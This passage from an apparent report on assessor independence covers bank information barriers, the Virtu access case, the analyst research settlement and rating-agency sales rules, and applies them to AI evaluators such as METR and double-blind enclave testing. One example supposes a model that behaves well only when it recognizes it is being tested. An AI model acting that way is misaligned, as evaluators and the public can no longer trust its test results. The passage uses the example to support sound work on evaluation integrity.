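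To account for public news, the researchers used difference-in-differences to compare affiliated funds with control funds that were outside the dealer's group and had never traded with the dealer. They tracked both groups from five trading days before the event to five days after. The affiliated funds did not start trading more before the event. If they had, the cause would more likely have been a source shared with the dealer, such as a research subscription, than a tip.

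A test that finds no effect is informative only if it would have detected one. Earlier research had shown that dealers pass information to regular clients, so Lee and his co-authors ran the same test on funds that often traded with the dealer but had a different owner. They excluded any client that traded with the dealer on the event day or in the following five days, so that trades between the two could not cause the rise. They then ran the test on pairs of funds with the same owner and no barrier between them.

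| Who made the large trade | Whose trading the test followed | Barrier between them | Rise in daily volume on the event day, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer | Funds with the same owner | Yes | None detected; the test rules out more than 0.53 |
| Dealer | Its regular clients | No, but separate owners | 0.76 |
| Fund | Dealer with the same owner | Yes | None detected; the test rules out more than 0.082 |
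| Fund | Dealers it regularly uses | No, but separate owners | 0.182 |
| Fund | Other funds with the same owner, using different dealers | No | 1.80 |
| Fund | Other funds with the same owner, using some of the same dealers | No | 3.15 |

These figures come from the December 2024 draft. A standard deviation measures how much a firm's trading normally varies from day to day. If a fund's daily trading total typically varies by $2 million, a rise of 0.53 standard deviations is about $1 million.

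The limits in the first and third rows matter more than the words "none detected". They are the largest rises consistent with the data at the 95% confidence level. For dealers the limit is 0.082, less than half of the rise among dealers that the fund regularly used, so the test would probably have detected sharing on that scale. For funds it is 0.53, about 70% of the rise among the dealer's regular clients, so a dealer could be passing a fair amount of information to funds in its own group without the test detecting it. Lee and colleagues call their null result precise, which seems right for the dealers but too strong for the funds.

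The barrier looks more effective when compared with the funds that had none, since even 0.53 is less than a third of their 1.80. If dealers and funds with the same owner would otherwise share as freely as two such funds do, the barrier is stopping most of the sharing. But they might share less even without a barrier, because a fund and a dealer are usually less alike in size and strategy than two funds are. The researchers divided the pairs of funds by size and strategy and found sharing in every group, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

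The test counts only increases in trading within a few days, so it would also miss tips that persuaded a fund not to trade and trades too small to raise the daily total much. The German banks' small trades might have gone unnoticed in such a test.

The results for regular clients matter for barrier design because dealers apparently shared with these outside clients what they kept from funds with the same owner. Strict rules about sharing information with colleagues don't stop people from sharing it with valued customers, so a barrier should cover both.

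### Has enforcement made barriers better?

Lee and his co-authors credit regulators. Most of the evidence of leaks predates the wave of rules that followed the 2008 crisis. Regulators such as the SEC now routinely fine firms for weak barriers even if nobody has shown that information was misused. Israel does not require or enforce these barriers, so the pressure in the shekel market has to come from abroad, mainly the US. This also helps the research, because banks have less reason to falsify the trades they report to the Bank of Israel when it doesn't police their barriers.

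The German results fit this explanation poorly because they come from 2012 to 2017. Lee and his co-authors suggest that the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US reform after the crisis, was still coming into force during those years. That may be part of the answer, but the German banks also faced European rules against insider trading, and a 2013 German law made banks with very large trading operations move them into separate subsidiaries by July 2016. Haselmann and his co-authors found similar signs of informed trading before and after that law. The law had many exemptions and kept risk management centralized, so it may not have been a strong test of separation.

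The two studies also concern different kinds of confidential information. What a currency dealer knows about a large order loses its value within days. A lender may know about a merger for weeks, and one well-timed purchase of shares can be very profitable, so people at the lender have a stronger temptation to misuse the information and more time to do it. The US study that found few leaks covers a period well before the crisis, so the evidence does not show that barriers consistently failed before 2008 and worked afterwards.

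Comparing the same firms before and after punishment gives more direct evidence. Betzer, Gider and Limbach (2022), in *Do Financial Advisors Matter for M&A Pre-Announcement Returns?*, studied how much a target company's share price rose shortly before a takeover bid became public, which can be a sign that someone leaked the plan. Some advisers' deals consistently had larger rises than others'. After the SEC took action against an adviser's senior staff for insider trading, the rises in that adviser's deals shrank relative to those in other advisers' deals. This suggests that punishing individuals reduces leaks, although the adviser may also have lost some of the clients that were more likely to leak.

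Shortening the time that information stays confidential may also help. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, describes research by Christopher Géczy and Jinghua Yan on 15 large US brokerages from 1999 to 2003. When company insiders sold shares through a brokerage, the same firm's market makers (traders who continuously offer to buy and sell) began offering the stock at more competitive prices, as if they had heard about the sales. They did so for about 8.5 minutes a day more than their competitors. Some of this may have been an honest effort to fill the client's order. The effect weakened after a rule in 2000 banned companies from giving favoured investors and analysts information they had not given the public.

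Enforcement has probably improved barriers, especially in the US, but it is unclear by how much. Running the shekel test on currency trades from before 2008 would answer much of the question.

### Shared passwords at Virtu

Even under the newer rules, a large firm could claim to have a barrier that it mostly lacked in practice. The SEC (2023) sued the broker Virtu Americas and its parent company, Virtu Financial. Virtu Americas carried out orders for large institutions and also traded for its own profit, and it told customers that it kept the two businesses apart. According to the complaint, from about January 2018 to early April 2019 practically anyone at the firm, including traders who might profit from the information, could open a database of customers' completed trades. Either of two generic usernames and passwords gave access, and staff widely knew and often shared them.

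The database held customers' names, what they had bought or sold, and the prices. As a hypothetical example, the SEC said a trader could have seen that a big customer had been buying a share all day, guessed that the customer would continue the next day, and bought first. The SEC also alleged that Virtu had told some customers that only employees who needed the data could see it.

Virtu gave a milder account, saying the data were "hypothetically accessible" to more employees than intended, in a statement quoted in the law firm Sidley Austin's bulletin, *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2023). Virtu said it had told the SEC about the problem itself, during a routine examination.

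In August 2024 a judge refused to dismiss the case. According to the National Law Review, lawyers for both sides agreed at the hearing that no earlier court decision directly addressed the 1988 duty to maintain a barrier. The SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025) reports that on 2 December 2025 the court entered a judgment to which Virtu Americas had agreed without admitting or denying the allegations. The judgment requires Virtu Americas to pay $2.5 million and prohibits it from violating that duty in future. The SEC dropped its other claims, including those about misleading customers and all those against the parent company.

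The penalty was small for a firm that, according to the SEC, handled about a quarter of all market orders from US retail investors at the time. The claims that the firm misled customers never reached a verdict, so the case sets no precedent on what a firm may say about its barrier.

When many people share the password to one account, the access log shows only that the account opened a file, so a later investigator cannot tell whether a trader or a clerk was using it. Giving each person their own account takes little effort and makes every other record of access more useful. A customer can also ask for a list of the accounts that can open its data and the name of the person behind each one, rather than just a description of the policy.

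### What a barrier costs

The leak that Martin and Chen found made analysts' forecasts more accurate. A perfect barrier would have denied that improvement to everyone who relied on the research. The borrowers had given the information to their lender in confidence, so the improvement doesn't justify letting it through. But a barrier can make an assessor worse at the job, and the loss may be largest where accuracy matters most. Among those borrowers, it would have been largest for companies with bad news.

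Not every leak has this benefit. Géczy and Yan thought the leak they found barely improved the accuracy of share prices, because the public learned about the insiders' sales within days anyway. Whether a leak helps depends on whether the recipient uses the information to make a better judgement or just to trade a little earlier than other people.

Evaluators of AI models face the same trade-off. Suppose one team discovers that a new model behaves well only when it recognizes that it is in a test. A colleague testing another developer's model would do a better job if she knew about this. She does not need to know which model it was, when its developer will release it, or how well it did. An evaluator can often separate the part of a secret that improves other assessments from the part that would help a competitor:

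| What the evaluator holds | Who could misuse it | Who needs it for the assessment | When it stops being sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model's abilities and testing dates | Rival developers, investors | The team testing it and whoever reviews the findings | Mostly on release |
| The model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Rivals, thieves | Nobody, if the test needs only the model's answers | When newer models overtake it |
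| Secret test questions and answers | The developer under test | The people who write, run and mark the test | When the evaluator publishes or retires the test |
| General testing methods | Sometimes a developer that wants to look good | Every tester | Often at once |

Leaks from banks are easier to detect than leaks from AI evaluators. When a banker leaks news of a merger, somebody usually trades on it and leaves a record. If an evaluator's employee tells a friend at one developer what another developer's model can do, the friend's company may only change its plans a little, which nobody outside could detect. Evaluators therefore have to rely much more than banks on limiting how many people know confidential information and on noticing their own mistakes.

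### METR's six levels

As of February 2026, METR has six levels of confidentiality, which cover its relationships with developers, its funding and access to models. The names of documents and chat channels start with the level, so nobody has to remember it. Staff cannot share a document outside METR unless someone has explicitly marked it for sharing.

When METR tests an unreleased model, only the people in that evaluation's silo can send the model questions or see its answers. Staff use a codename for the model, such as "playful-panda", even in private conversation between two people who both know which model it is. They call the company that made it "the playful-panda lab". METR makes a separate secret copy of its testing code for each such evaluation, because changes to the code might reveal something about the model. It shares its own methods and tasks more widely among staff and eventually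 publishes much of this work. This limits the drawbacks of the silos, although fewer colleagues can check the evidence behind a finding.

METR controls access to models through a chain of individual checks, down to a separate authorization for each request, which is roughly the opposite of Virtu's shared passwords. METR also periodically reviews who has access to what, and its systems repeat any alert that nobody has dealt with within 12 hours.

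The rules also cover conversation, which matters if Massa and Rehman were right about how information travelled between banks and funds. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR's list of easy mistakes includes displaying meeting names on a screen outside a room, talking in rooms with poor soundproofing, and betting on public prediction markets about something one knows from work. METR also warns staff against confirming that it does not have access to a particular model, because a listener could work out by elimination which models it does have access to. Staff record slips and near-misses in a log and discuss what went wrong. The log depends on people reporting themselves, so METR praises those who handle secrets carefully and encourages staff to flag lapses.

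These measures reduce the chance that an evaluator serving several competing developers will leak one developer's secrets to another, or that an employee will profit from them. METR says the measures contributed to its SOC 2 Type I certification. For that certification, an auditor checks whether the controls are suitably designed at one point in time, not whether they work over the following year.

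These restrictions do nothing about METR's need for access to the next model, and one rule might add slightly to the pressure. The policy asks staff not to make sweeping remarks about a developer, such as saying it is nowhere near having some capability, except in official communication. Staff may still make specific points that public information supports. The rule is sensible, because a casual insult from someone with inside knowledge can reveal a secret. But it also makes it harder for employees who think METR has been too gentle with a company to say so publicly, and outsiders can't tell whether they are silent because of confidentiality or because METR depends on the developer for access.

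Information can leak out of a silo through people who manage several at once, as the German banks' risk managers did. Suppose a manager sees that an unreleased model is alarmingly good at cyberattacks and moves three researchers to cybersecurity the next morning. Other staff may guess why, even though nobody has broken a rule. The manager could make such guesses less likely by reassigning staff on a fixed schedule, but would then react more slowly.

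### Tests that neither side can see

A barrier inside the evaluator depends on people behaving well. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot that tries to avoid giving people the secrets at all. According to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), before the pilot an outside evaluator with secret questions had to either send them to the developer, which might train on them, or obtain the model's weights, which the developer would not want to hand over. Contracts and promises not to keep records of the questions reduced the risk, but the evaluator had to trust the developer to honour them.

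In the pilot, Google tested a Gemini Flash Lite model with Singapore's AI Safety Institute, OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons. The model answered the test questions inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer designed so that even the machine's operator cannot read its contents. The evaluator cannot see the model's weights, and Google cannot see the questions. Both sides can verify this using cryptographic evidence.

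Keeping the test questions from developers would have solved much of the information problem with FrontierMath, where outsiders had to rely on a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the questions. It also lets the evaluator reuse the questions to test the next model. But if Google believes that a bad score came from faulty questions, it cannot look at them, so someone else has to check them.

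The method suits fixed lists of questions best. Much of the most serious testing of dangerous abilities consists of experts trying one approach after another, often with help from the developer's engineers. Those engineers would learn what the experts were trying. Evaluators would also need proof that the model in the enclave is the one the public will use, because a developer could otherwise submit a more cautious version.

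An enclave leaves most of the commercial pressure on the evaluator in place. Google cannot object to questions it never sees, so the evaluator has somewhat more freedom in what it asks. But the developer still decides which models to submit, which evaluators to invite and whether to invite them again. Using an enclave also doesn't determine who may publish the score.

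## Taking pay and supervision away from the commercial side

An enclave or a codename doesn't change who decides an assessor's bonus. The best evidence on what happens when someone else decides it comes from stock analysts at US investment banks. In 2003 and 2004 regulators imposed a strict separation on twelve firms, while the rest of the industry faced only looser rules, so researchers can compare the two groups.

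### How banks paid analysts in the 1990s

*Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) describes two main influences on an analyst's pay. The first was reputation, especially the analyst's place in a yearly poll of more than 750 money managers and institutions. The second was revenue, which was easiest to measure when it came from underwriting (selling a company's new shares or bonds to investors). Analysts who helped win underwriting work sometimes got part of the fee, but more often they got bonuses two to four times as large as those of analysts who had not helped. At the largest banks, promotion to managing director also went mostly to analysts who brought in underwriting fees.

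Companies wanted a well-known analyst too. In surveys of executives who had taken their companies public, about 75% called the research department and its analyst key factors in choosing the lead underwriter. The same analyst might therefore help bankers win the client, investigate the company, market the shares and then advise investors whether to buy them. In 1992 the Wall Street Journal printed a Morgan Stanley memo that stated a firm-wide policy, covering research as well: "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

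Michaely and Womack noted that the close links between analysts and bankers did not violate the "Chinese wall". A bank could stop confidential information from crossing the wall and still let its bankers reward analysts for praising clients.

To see whether the praise was reliable, they studied 391 companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 and 1991. They found 214 "buy" recommendations from the year after each offering, 112 by the lead underwriter's own analyst and 102 by analysts at other firms. They then compared each share's return with the return on companies of similar size:

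| Average return above or below similar-sized companies | Lead underwriter's analyst said "buy" | Another firm's analyst said "buy" |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| From the recommendation to a year later | −5.3% | +13.1% |

The gap after a year was 18.4 percentage points, or 15.5 after adjusting for differences such as company size and industry. Underwriters' analysts also tended to recommend shares that had just fallen, which is when a client most wants help. Investors seem to have discounted these recommendations a little, since prices rose less on the news, but that difference could be due to chance.

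In the paper, companies that only outside analysts had recommended were 45% ahead of similar-sized companies two years after the offering, while those that only the underwriter had recommended were 18.1% behind. These figures need care. They are measured from the offering price, so the 45% includes gains that came before the outside analysts recommended anything.

The returns suggest that an underwriter's analysts give worse advice than other analysts, despite knowing the company unusually well. This is not simply because underwriters employed worse analysts. At 12 of the 14 largest underwriters, the analysts' recommendations of other banks' offerings did better than their recommendations of their own bank's.

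These tests do not rule out two innocent explanations. A company may hire the bank that thinks most highly of it, and an analyst who has worked on an offering may grow attached to it and overlook bad news. Changing how the bank pays analysts would not prevent either.

Optimistic recommendations also may not have won banks more business. Ljungqvist, Marston and Wilhelm, in *Competing for Securities Underwriting Mandates*, studied 16,625 US share and bond offerings from December 1993 to June 2002 and found no evidence that aggressive recommendations helped a bank win the work. If they are right, banks lost less business than they feared when they let analysts be honest. But analysts would still have felt pressure to be optimistic as long as the bankers who influenced their bonuses believed that optimism won business.

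### What the settlement required

In April 2003 the SEC, the New York attorney general and other regulators settled with ten firms in what became known as the Global Research Analyst Settlement. The regulators alleged that bankers had improperly influenced analysts from about mid-1999 to mid-2001 or later. According to the SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003), they accused three of the firms, Credit Suisse First Boston, Merrill Lynch and Salomon Smith Barney, of publishing fraudulent research. The firms neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Two more firms settled on much the same terms in 2004.

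The first ten firms paid roughly $1.4 billion: $487.5 million in penalties, $387.5 million in repaid gains, $432.5 million to buy independent research for their customers, and $80 million for investor education. Salomon Smith Barney alone paid $400 million. The SEC's *Statement Regarding Global Settlement Related to Analyst Conflicts of Interest* (2003) adds that the firms could not deduct the penalties from their taxes or claim them from an insurer. Two star analysts, Jack Grubman and Henry Blodget, also paid penalties and accepted lifetime bans from working for brokers or investment advisers.

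The SEC's *Addendum A* contains the operating rules, which a federal judge approved that October as part of the court's judgment. They are a useful model because they deal with pressure route by route, and because their gaps are easy to see:

| Subject | Requirement | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting lines | Analysts may not report to or through bankers. The heads of research and banking may share a boss only if that person has no direct responsibility for banking | The shared boss still wants the whole firm to make money |
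| Budget | Senior managers outside banking set the research budget, without bankers' input or regard to banking revenue. The board's audit committee reviews the process yearly | They may consider the firm's overall revenue |
| Pay | Bankers have no say. A significant part of a lead analyst's pay depends on measures of quality and accuracy. Managers write the criteria in advance and record the basis of each decision, and a board committee reviews the process yearly | Pay may depend on the firm's overall results |
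| Coverage | Bankers have no say in whether analysts start or stop covering a particular company. A firm that stops must publish a final report and its reason | The firm may decide to cover every company it underwrites |
| Contact | Analysts may not help to win banking business. Bankers may ask for an analyst's view of a deal only through research managers or with legal or compliance staff present | People can talk outside the office |
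| Review | A committee without bankers checks changes in ratings and "material" changes in price targets | The firm decides what is material |

One of the smaller terms required the committee that decides whether a bank should take on a deal to let an analyst speak without the bankers working on the deal in the room. The committee could also ask for the analyst's opinion in front of them. The requirement takes almost no effort to follow, and it gives the analyst a chance to object privately.

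The largest gap is that analysts' pay is still linked to the firm's overall results. *Securities Research* (2012), by GAO, the congressional audit office, reports that state regulators, investors and academics all pointed to this link. If banking produces much of a firm's profit, an analyst knows that a harsh rating could reduce everyone's bonus, including their own. A consumer group told GAO that only a ban on firms doing both research and banking would remove the conflict. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, similarly told Frontline's *The Wall Street Fix* in 2003 that the settlement meant little without a complete separation of the two.

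### Twelve banks and the rest

Analysts across the industry began to issue less favorable ratings in mid-2000, as the boom in technology shares ended and almost three years before the settlement. Brad Barber and colleagues, in one of ten studies that GAO reviewed, found that "buy" ratings had once outnumbered "sell" ratings by 35 to 1, and that the ratio had fallen to 3 to 1 by June 2003. Anyone who simply compared ratings before and after 2003 would therefore mistake the effect of the crash for an effect of the settlement.

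Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017), in *Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias*, addressed this problem by comparing the twelve sanctioned banks with other banks. Between 2002 and 2005, NASD and the New York Stock Exchange tightened their rules for all brokers. The new rules stopped bankers from supervising analysts or approving their reports, banned pay based on particular banking deals, and prohibited retaliation against analysts who criticized a client. The sanctioned banks also had to follow the settlement. If the industry rules were enough, bias should have fallen at both groups of banks.

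Larocque, in a summary published under the same title, explains the measure. For each recommendation from 1998 to 2009, the researchers calculated

relative recommendation = the analyst's rating − the median rating from all analysts covering that company

If "hold" counts as 3 and "buy" as 4, an analyst who says "buy" when the median is "hold" scores +1. If market-wide pessimism lowers every rating by one step, the score stays the same. The researchers then compared affiliated and unaffiliated analysts. Many earlier studies had counted mainly share underwriting as a business tie, but this one also counted bond underwriting and advice on mergers.

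Before the settlement, affiliated analysts were too optimistic at both the sanctioned banks and the others. Afterwards the bias fell by as much as 81% at the sanctioned banks, and it had disappeared by the end of the period. It remained strong at the other banks, where affiliated analysts still gave good ratings more often, and bad ratings less often, than other analysts did. Many banks had switched from five rating levels to three, but this did not explain the result.

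Regulators did not choose the twelve sanctioned banks at random, which weakens the comparison. They may have picked the worst offenders, and extreme behaviour often moves back toward the average on its own. But that alone would have left the sanctioned banks about as biased as the others. They ended up less biased than the others, so the settlement probably did have an effect.

It is harder to say which part of the settlement worked. The twelve banks got stricter separation, heavy penalties and terrible publicity at about the same time. Corwin and colleagues think the main cause was that publishing biased research had become riskier for a sanctioned bank. That explanation covers both fear of another penalty and fear of more headlines, which the data cannot separate.

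The bias that remained at sanctioned banks came from analysts hired before the settlement, while those hired afterward showed none. Newcomers at the other banks were as biased as their longer-serving colleagues, so being new was not enough to remove the bias. If fear of punishment were the whole explanation, the earlier hires at sanctioned banks should have changed just as fast, because they faced the same risk. Larocque suggests that culture, hiring or training had changed, which would make sense if bankers no longer had a say in who got rewarded.

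A study of leaks suggests that fear explains the improvement after the settlement better than the rules on pay do. *Changes in trading behavior of analyst-affiliated institutions* (Hwang, 2021) looked at companies that shareholders had sued. Investment institutions tied to an analyst's firm tended to sell their shares in such a company before their own analyst downgraded it, as if someone had warned them. After the settlement, this pattern weakened at sanctioned institutions but stayed strong at other institutions. The settlement's main terms separated analysts from bankers but did much less to separate analysts from colleagues who managed investments, so the change more likely reflects a general increase in caution.

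Each sanctioned bank also had to hire an independent monitor to assess its policies. According to GAO, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which succeeded NASD, examined all twelve banks for compliance with the settlement at least once from 2005 to 2010, and five of them four or five times. Eight of the 36 examinations found problems, mostly with disclosure. At one bank, the system meant to block electronic messages between analysts and bankers had failed for nearly nine months.

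FINRA punished brokers ten times in those years for breaking the industry's rules on conflicts between research and banking. Five cases were against banks in the settlement and were largely about disclosure. Of the five against other firms, three were for letting bankers influence analysts' pay. The numbers are small, but some firms outside the settlement seem to have been ignoring the basic rule against such influence, so the rule's wording may not have been the main problem.

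Other research is more favourable to the industry rules. In a 2009 study that GAO summarises, Ohad Kadan and colleagues compared recommendations from November 2000 to August 2002 with those from September 2002 to December 2004. In the earlier period, analysts at brokers that had recently underwritten a company's securities were more likely than others to say "buy". That bias largely disappeared in the later period, although these analysts were still less likely to say "hold" or "sell". The data ended in 2004 and the comparison was based on recent underwriting, so the study may have missed bias that came from other business ties or lasted longer at the banks outside the settlement.

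Reducing bias did not always improve research. Of two studies of earnings forecasts in GAO's review, one found that exaggeration declined, while the other found that investment banks' forecasts became less accurate relative to other analysts' forecasts. As with leaks from lenders, contact with the commercial side can give analysts useful information as well as put pressure on them.

### Review committees and the 10% line

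The review committees are the only part of the settlement that a researcher has been able to test more or less separately. Piorkowski (2024), in *Equity Research Departments' Internal Review Policies and Analysts' Information Production*, studied target prices, which are analysts' forecasts of what a share will be worth. The settlement required the committees to review "material" changes to target prices before publication where practicable. UBS disclosed that its threshold for a material change was 10%.

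Piorkowski found that after the settlement, UBS's analysts made fewer target changes above 10%, more below 10%, and more overall than before. An analyst who wants to go from $100 to $116 can avoid the committee by publishing $108 first and $116 later. The number of target changes also dropped suddenly at 10% at Morgan Stanley and Lehman Brothers, so Piorkowski inferred that they used the same threshold.

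Target price changes that went to review were published later. The delay occurred mostly when the company's earnings had surprised investors only a little, which suggests that committees worked faster when clients were waiting. But the reviewed targets were no less optimistic than those that analysts kept below the review threshold, or than those from sanctioned banks without a visible threshold. Target prices became less optimistic at the sanctioned banks generally, so something other than review, either in the settlement or in the market, was probably responsible.

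This shows that a fixed, known trigger for review gives people a reason to stay just below it. A committee that also reviewed a random sample of small changes would be harder to avoid. The evidence doesn't prove that review is useless, because banks without a visible threshold may also have reviewed some large changes, which would hide a benefit.

Piorkowski had to infer the thresholds because he could not get the policies. He wrote to the banks, but they did not answer. He also asked the SEC for the independent monitors' reports, but it withheld them under an exemption for financial institutions. Investors who were supposed to trust the separation therefore could not read the most detailed accounts of how each bank ran it.

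### Letting analysts back into share offerings

The Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of 2012 provides a test in the opposite direction. It relaxed limits on analysts' involvement in smaller companies' initial public offerings, for example by letting analysts join meetings with company managers and bankers, but it kept the restrictions on analysts' pay.

Michael Dambra, Laura Field, Matthew Gustafson and Kevin Pisciotta found in a 2018 study that analysts who could now be more involved in an offering wrote more optimistic and less accurate first reports, and that share prices reacted less to them. Investors who bought after these reports lost more than 3% of their money by the company's next earnings announcement.

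Contact with bankers is a more likely explanation for the optimistic forecasts than the Act's looser disclosure rules for these companies, which might have made forecasting harder but would not obviously make forecasts more optimistic. Even when bankers cannot influence an analyst's pay, an analyst in those meetings may feel part of the team, or may see more clearly what a bad report would cost the firm. Fixing pay while leaving the assessor in sales meetings therefore seems to be a mistake.

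### The end of the settlement terms

The settlement allowed its terms to be replaced once regulators had written suitable rules. A court removed some terms in 2010, mostly those with equivalents in the industry's rules. In 2015 FINRA adopted Rule 2241, which covers the same conflicts at all its member firms. In 2025 the banks asked the court to remove the remaining terms.

The SEC (2025) consented to the change on 5 December 2025. In its court filing, the SEC relied on the settlement's provision for later changes and on Rule 2241, and said the change was in the public interest. It said it was not adopting the banks' arguments.

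The banks had complained mainly about the near-total ban on direct contact. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025) lists some of their examples. A banker could not ask an analyst for the dial-in details of a public call, listen silently to an analyst's call with a company's managers, or tell an analyst that a client wanted an introduction. These complaints are fair, but they justify adding a few exceptions rather than ending supervised contact.

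SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda gave a broader reason. He argued that Wall Street has published much less research since 2004, particularly on small and medium-sized companies, and that this was no coincidence (quoted in Lynn 2025, *A Long Time Coming*). But the settlement bound only twelve firms, and several have since merged or closed. Robert Cook, FINRA's chief executive, supported ending the terms but attributes the decline to "a variety of factors".

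Cook's *Time to Move On* also reports that the federal court in New York has approved the changes. The piece is undated, but it responds to an article that Levitt published on 21 December 2025. Levitt, who had originally thought the settlement too weak, warned in the article against abandoning it and focused on the supervised conversations.

Rule 2241 keeps much of the separation. Bankers still may not supervise analysts, review their draft reports or influence their pay. A firm may not base an analyst's pay on contributions to banking, and analysts may not solicit banking business. Firms must also maintain information barriers and disclose conflicts. The rule is broader than the settlement in some ways, because it covers conflicts unrelated to banking and applies to more than 250 firms that the settlement did not bind.

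Each firm may now decide when contact needs to be supervised. Freshfields' *SEC Retires Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) contrasts the old regime, which a court oversaw, with the new one, in which FINRA and the SEC examine firms and enforce a rule that gives firms more freedom to design their own safeguards.

Cook's best evidence against the settlement is that in 2014 analysts at several firms, some bound by it and some not, improperly tried to win business from a company planning to sell shares. FINRA punished firms in both groups under its own rules, and no regulator has ever brought a case of this kind under the settlement. The episode shows that the settlement did not stop every violation. It is weaker evidence about bias, because enforcement cases include only the violations that regulators catch.

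For the same reason, Cook's claim that FINRA's rules have "proven effective" needs better support. According to Corwin and colleagues, the industry rules that preceded Rule 2241 did little to reduce bias at large banks outside the settlement. Rule 2241 is stricter and may work better. FINRA enforces it to some extent. Global Relay's *FINRA Rule 2241* lists a $2.5 million fine against Deutsche Bank over disclosure and supervision in its research, apparently imposed before the settlement terms ended.

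Researchers can now reverse the original comparison and check whether affiliated analysts at the formerly sanctioned banks become more optimistic than those at other banks. The court's approval is too recent for such a check to be very informative yet. If the older analysts' bad habits took years to fade, they may also take years to return.

### What an AI evaluator can copy

An evaluation organization can adopt most of the settlement's internal rules without a regulator. Its nearest equivalent to a banker is whoever negotiates contracts, funding and model access with developers.

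| Rule for banks | Version for an AI evaluator | Record that an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Bankers have no say in analysts' pay or reviews | Negotiators have no say in testers' pay, reviews or promotion | Criteria written in advance, and the reason for each decision |
| The research budget ignores banking revenue | The board fixes the testing budget before it knows which developers will renew | Dated board minutes |
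| Bankers and analysts discuss deals under supervision | Negotiators discuss unpublished findings with testers only when a third person is present | Log of who spoke, when and about which model |
| The analyst can address the deal committee alone | The lead tester can address the board about a disputed finding without the negotiator | Minutes, including any disagreement |
| The firm publishes a final report when coverage stops | The evaluator announces that it has stopped testing a developer, and why | The public notice |

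The last rule would have ruled out silent exits from METR's pilot, if the developers had agreed to it at the start.

Supervision should cover commercial conversations but not most technical ones. Testers may need to speak to a developer's engineers many times a day, and having a compliance officer on every call would slow the work for little benefit. The banks complained about dial-in details because the rule made no allowance for trivial contact. The JOBS Act evidence suggests that testers should be kept out of meetings about the next contract, even if their knowledge would help to win it.

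Paying for accuracy is harder. A bank can compare an analyst's forecast with the share price a year later, but there is no comparable public measure of how dangerous a model is. An evaluator could have a second team repeat a sample of tests with more time, to see what the first team missed. Rewarding testers for each dangerous ability they find would create the opposite bias, towards overstating the danger.

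Separation is also harder in a small organization. One client's fees may barely affect a large bank's overall results, but in an evaluator with thirty staff, everyone may know that one developer supplies the models for half the work. The same director may also have to negotiate access and approve reports. The organization can at least give the final decision on findings to a board member who doesn't negotiate access. The same rules on pay could protect a safety team inside an AI company, though shares in the employer would again tie the team's pay to overall results, and much more strongly.

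An evaluator usually has no enforcer that can penalize it. The sanctioned banks answered to a court, hired outside monitors, were examined repeatedly and had already paid heavy penalties. Two of their analysts had lost their careers. Even the banks outside the settlement had a regulator that could fine them, and their analysts stayed biased. An evaluator with good rules but nobody to enforce them is in a weaker position than those banks were, unless its staff care much more about honest findings.

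Some of them probably do, and the lack of bias among newcomers at the sanctioned banks suggests that hiring can matter a lot. A charitable funder could add outside pressure by making part of a grant depend on a yearly inspection of pay decisions and contact logs. It should choose the inspector itself and require publication of the report, which the SEC never did with the banks' monitors. The funder would also need to be willing to withhold the money, which it may hesitate to do if few other organizations can run the tests.

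## Keeping sales staff out of the assessment

The SEC examines every registered US credit rating agency each year, and since June 2015 it has barred anyone who sells an agency's services from taking part in its ratings. At least three agencies broke the rule anyway, and the SEC's orders against them describe in detail how they did so.

The rule came out of the 2008 financial crisis. Agencies had given high grades to many bonds backed by subprime mortgages (home loans to people with weak credit), and investors then lost heavily on them. SEC staff examined how the three largest agencies had rated such bonds. According to the SEC's *Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2014), employees who brought in business appeared to have told colleagues, including those who wrote the rating criteria, about their commercial concerns. A single change of criteria can raise many ratings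 at once, so pressure on the people who write the criteria can do more damage than pressure over one bond.

### The 2014 rule

In 2010 Congress told the SEC to stop sales and marketing considerations from influencing ratings. The resulting rule, 17g-5(c)(8), covers everyone who helps to determine or monitor a rating, or to develop or approve the methods behind it. An agency may not issue or maintain the rating if any of these people also takes part in selling or marketing the services of the agency or its affiliates, or is influenced by sales or marketing considerations.

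An older rule already barred analysts from negotiating fees. The SEC's first draft of the new rule covered only people who worked on both sales and ratings. Commenters objected that managers could still pressure analysts, so the SEC added the ban on influence. It listed several forms of influence to look for, including pay and performance reviews that reward inflated ratings, clients who threaten to leave, and compliance staff who push for a higher rating after a client complains.

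The ban on doing both jobs is the easier part to enforce, because the SEC only has to show who did what, not that the rating would otherwise have been lower. If a salesperson tries to influence a rating and fails, the agency may still have broken the rule. S&P, one of the three largest agencies, had asked for a milder rule that would have let agencies manage the conflict through their own procedures.

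Anyone who borrows this rule has to decide what counts as selling. The SEC included both asking a company for its business and quoting the price of a rating to a company that calls. An analyst may speak about credit risk at a conference if the talk doesn't promote the agency's services. If a company agrees to only one meeting, the agency can bring both its analysts and its sales staff, as long as each group leaves the room for the other's part.

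A small rating agency can apply for an exemption if it has too few people to separate sales from ratings. Senator Carl Levin objected that an agency too small to separate them should not qualify for registration. An AI evaluator with a handful of staff must likewise choose between accepting weaker separation and turning down some kinds of work.

### Morningstar's ban on fee talk

Morningstar Credit Ratings wanted to grow in unusual asset-backed securities, such as bonds repaid from aircraft leases. It had an "Analytical Firewall Policy" and a code of conduct, but these only barred analysts from discussing fees or negotiating terms. That matches the older rule on fees, so the firm may simply have failed to update its policy when the new rule took effect.

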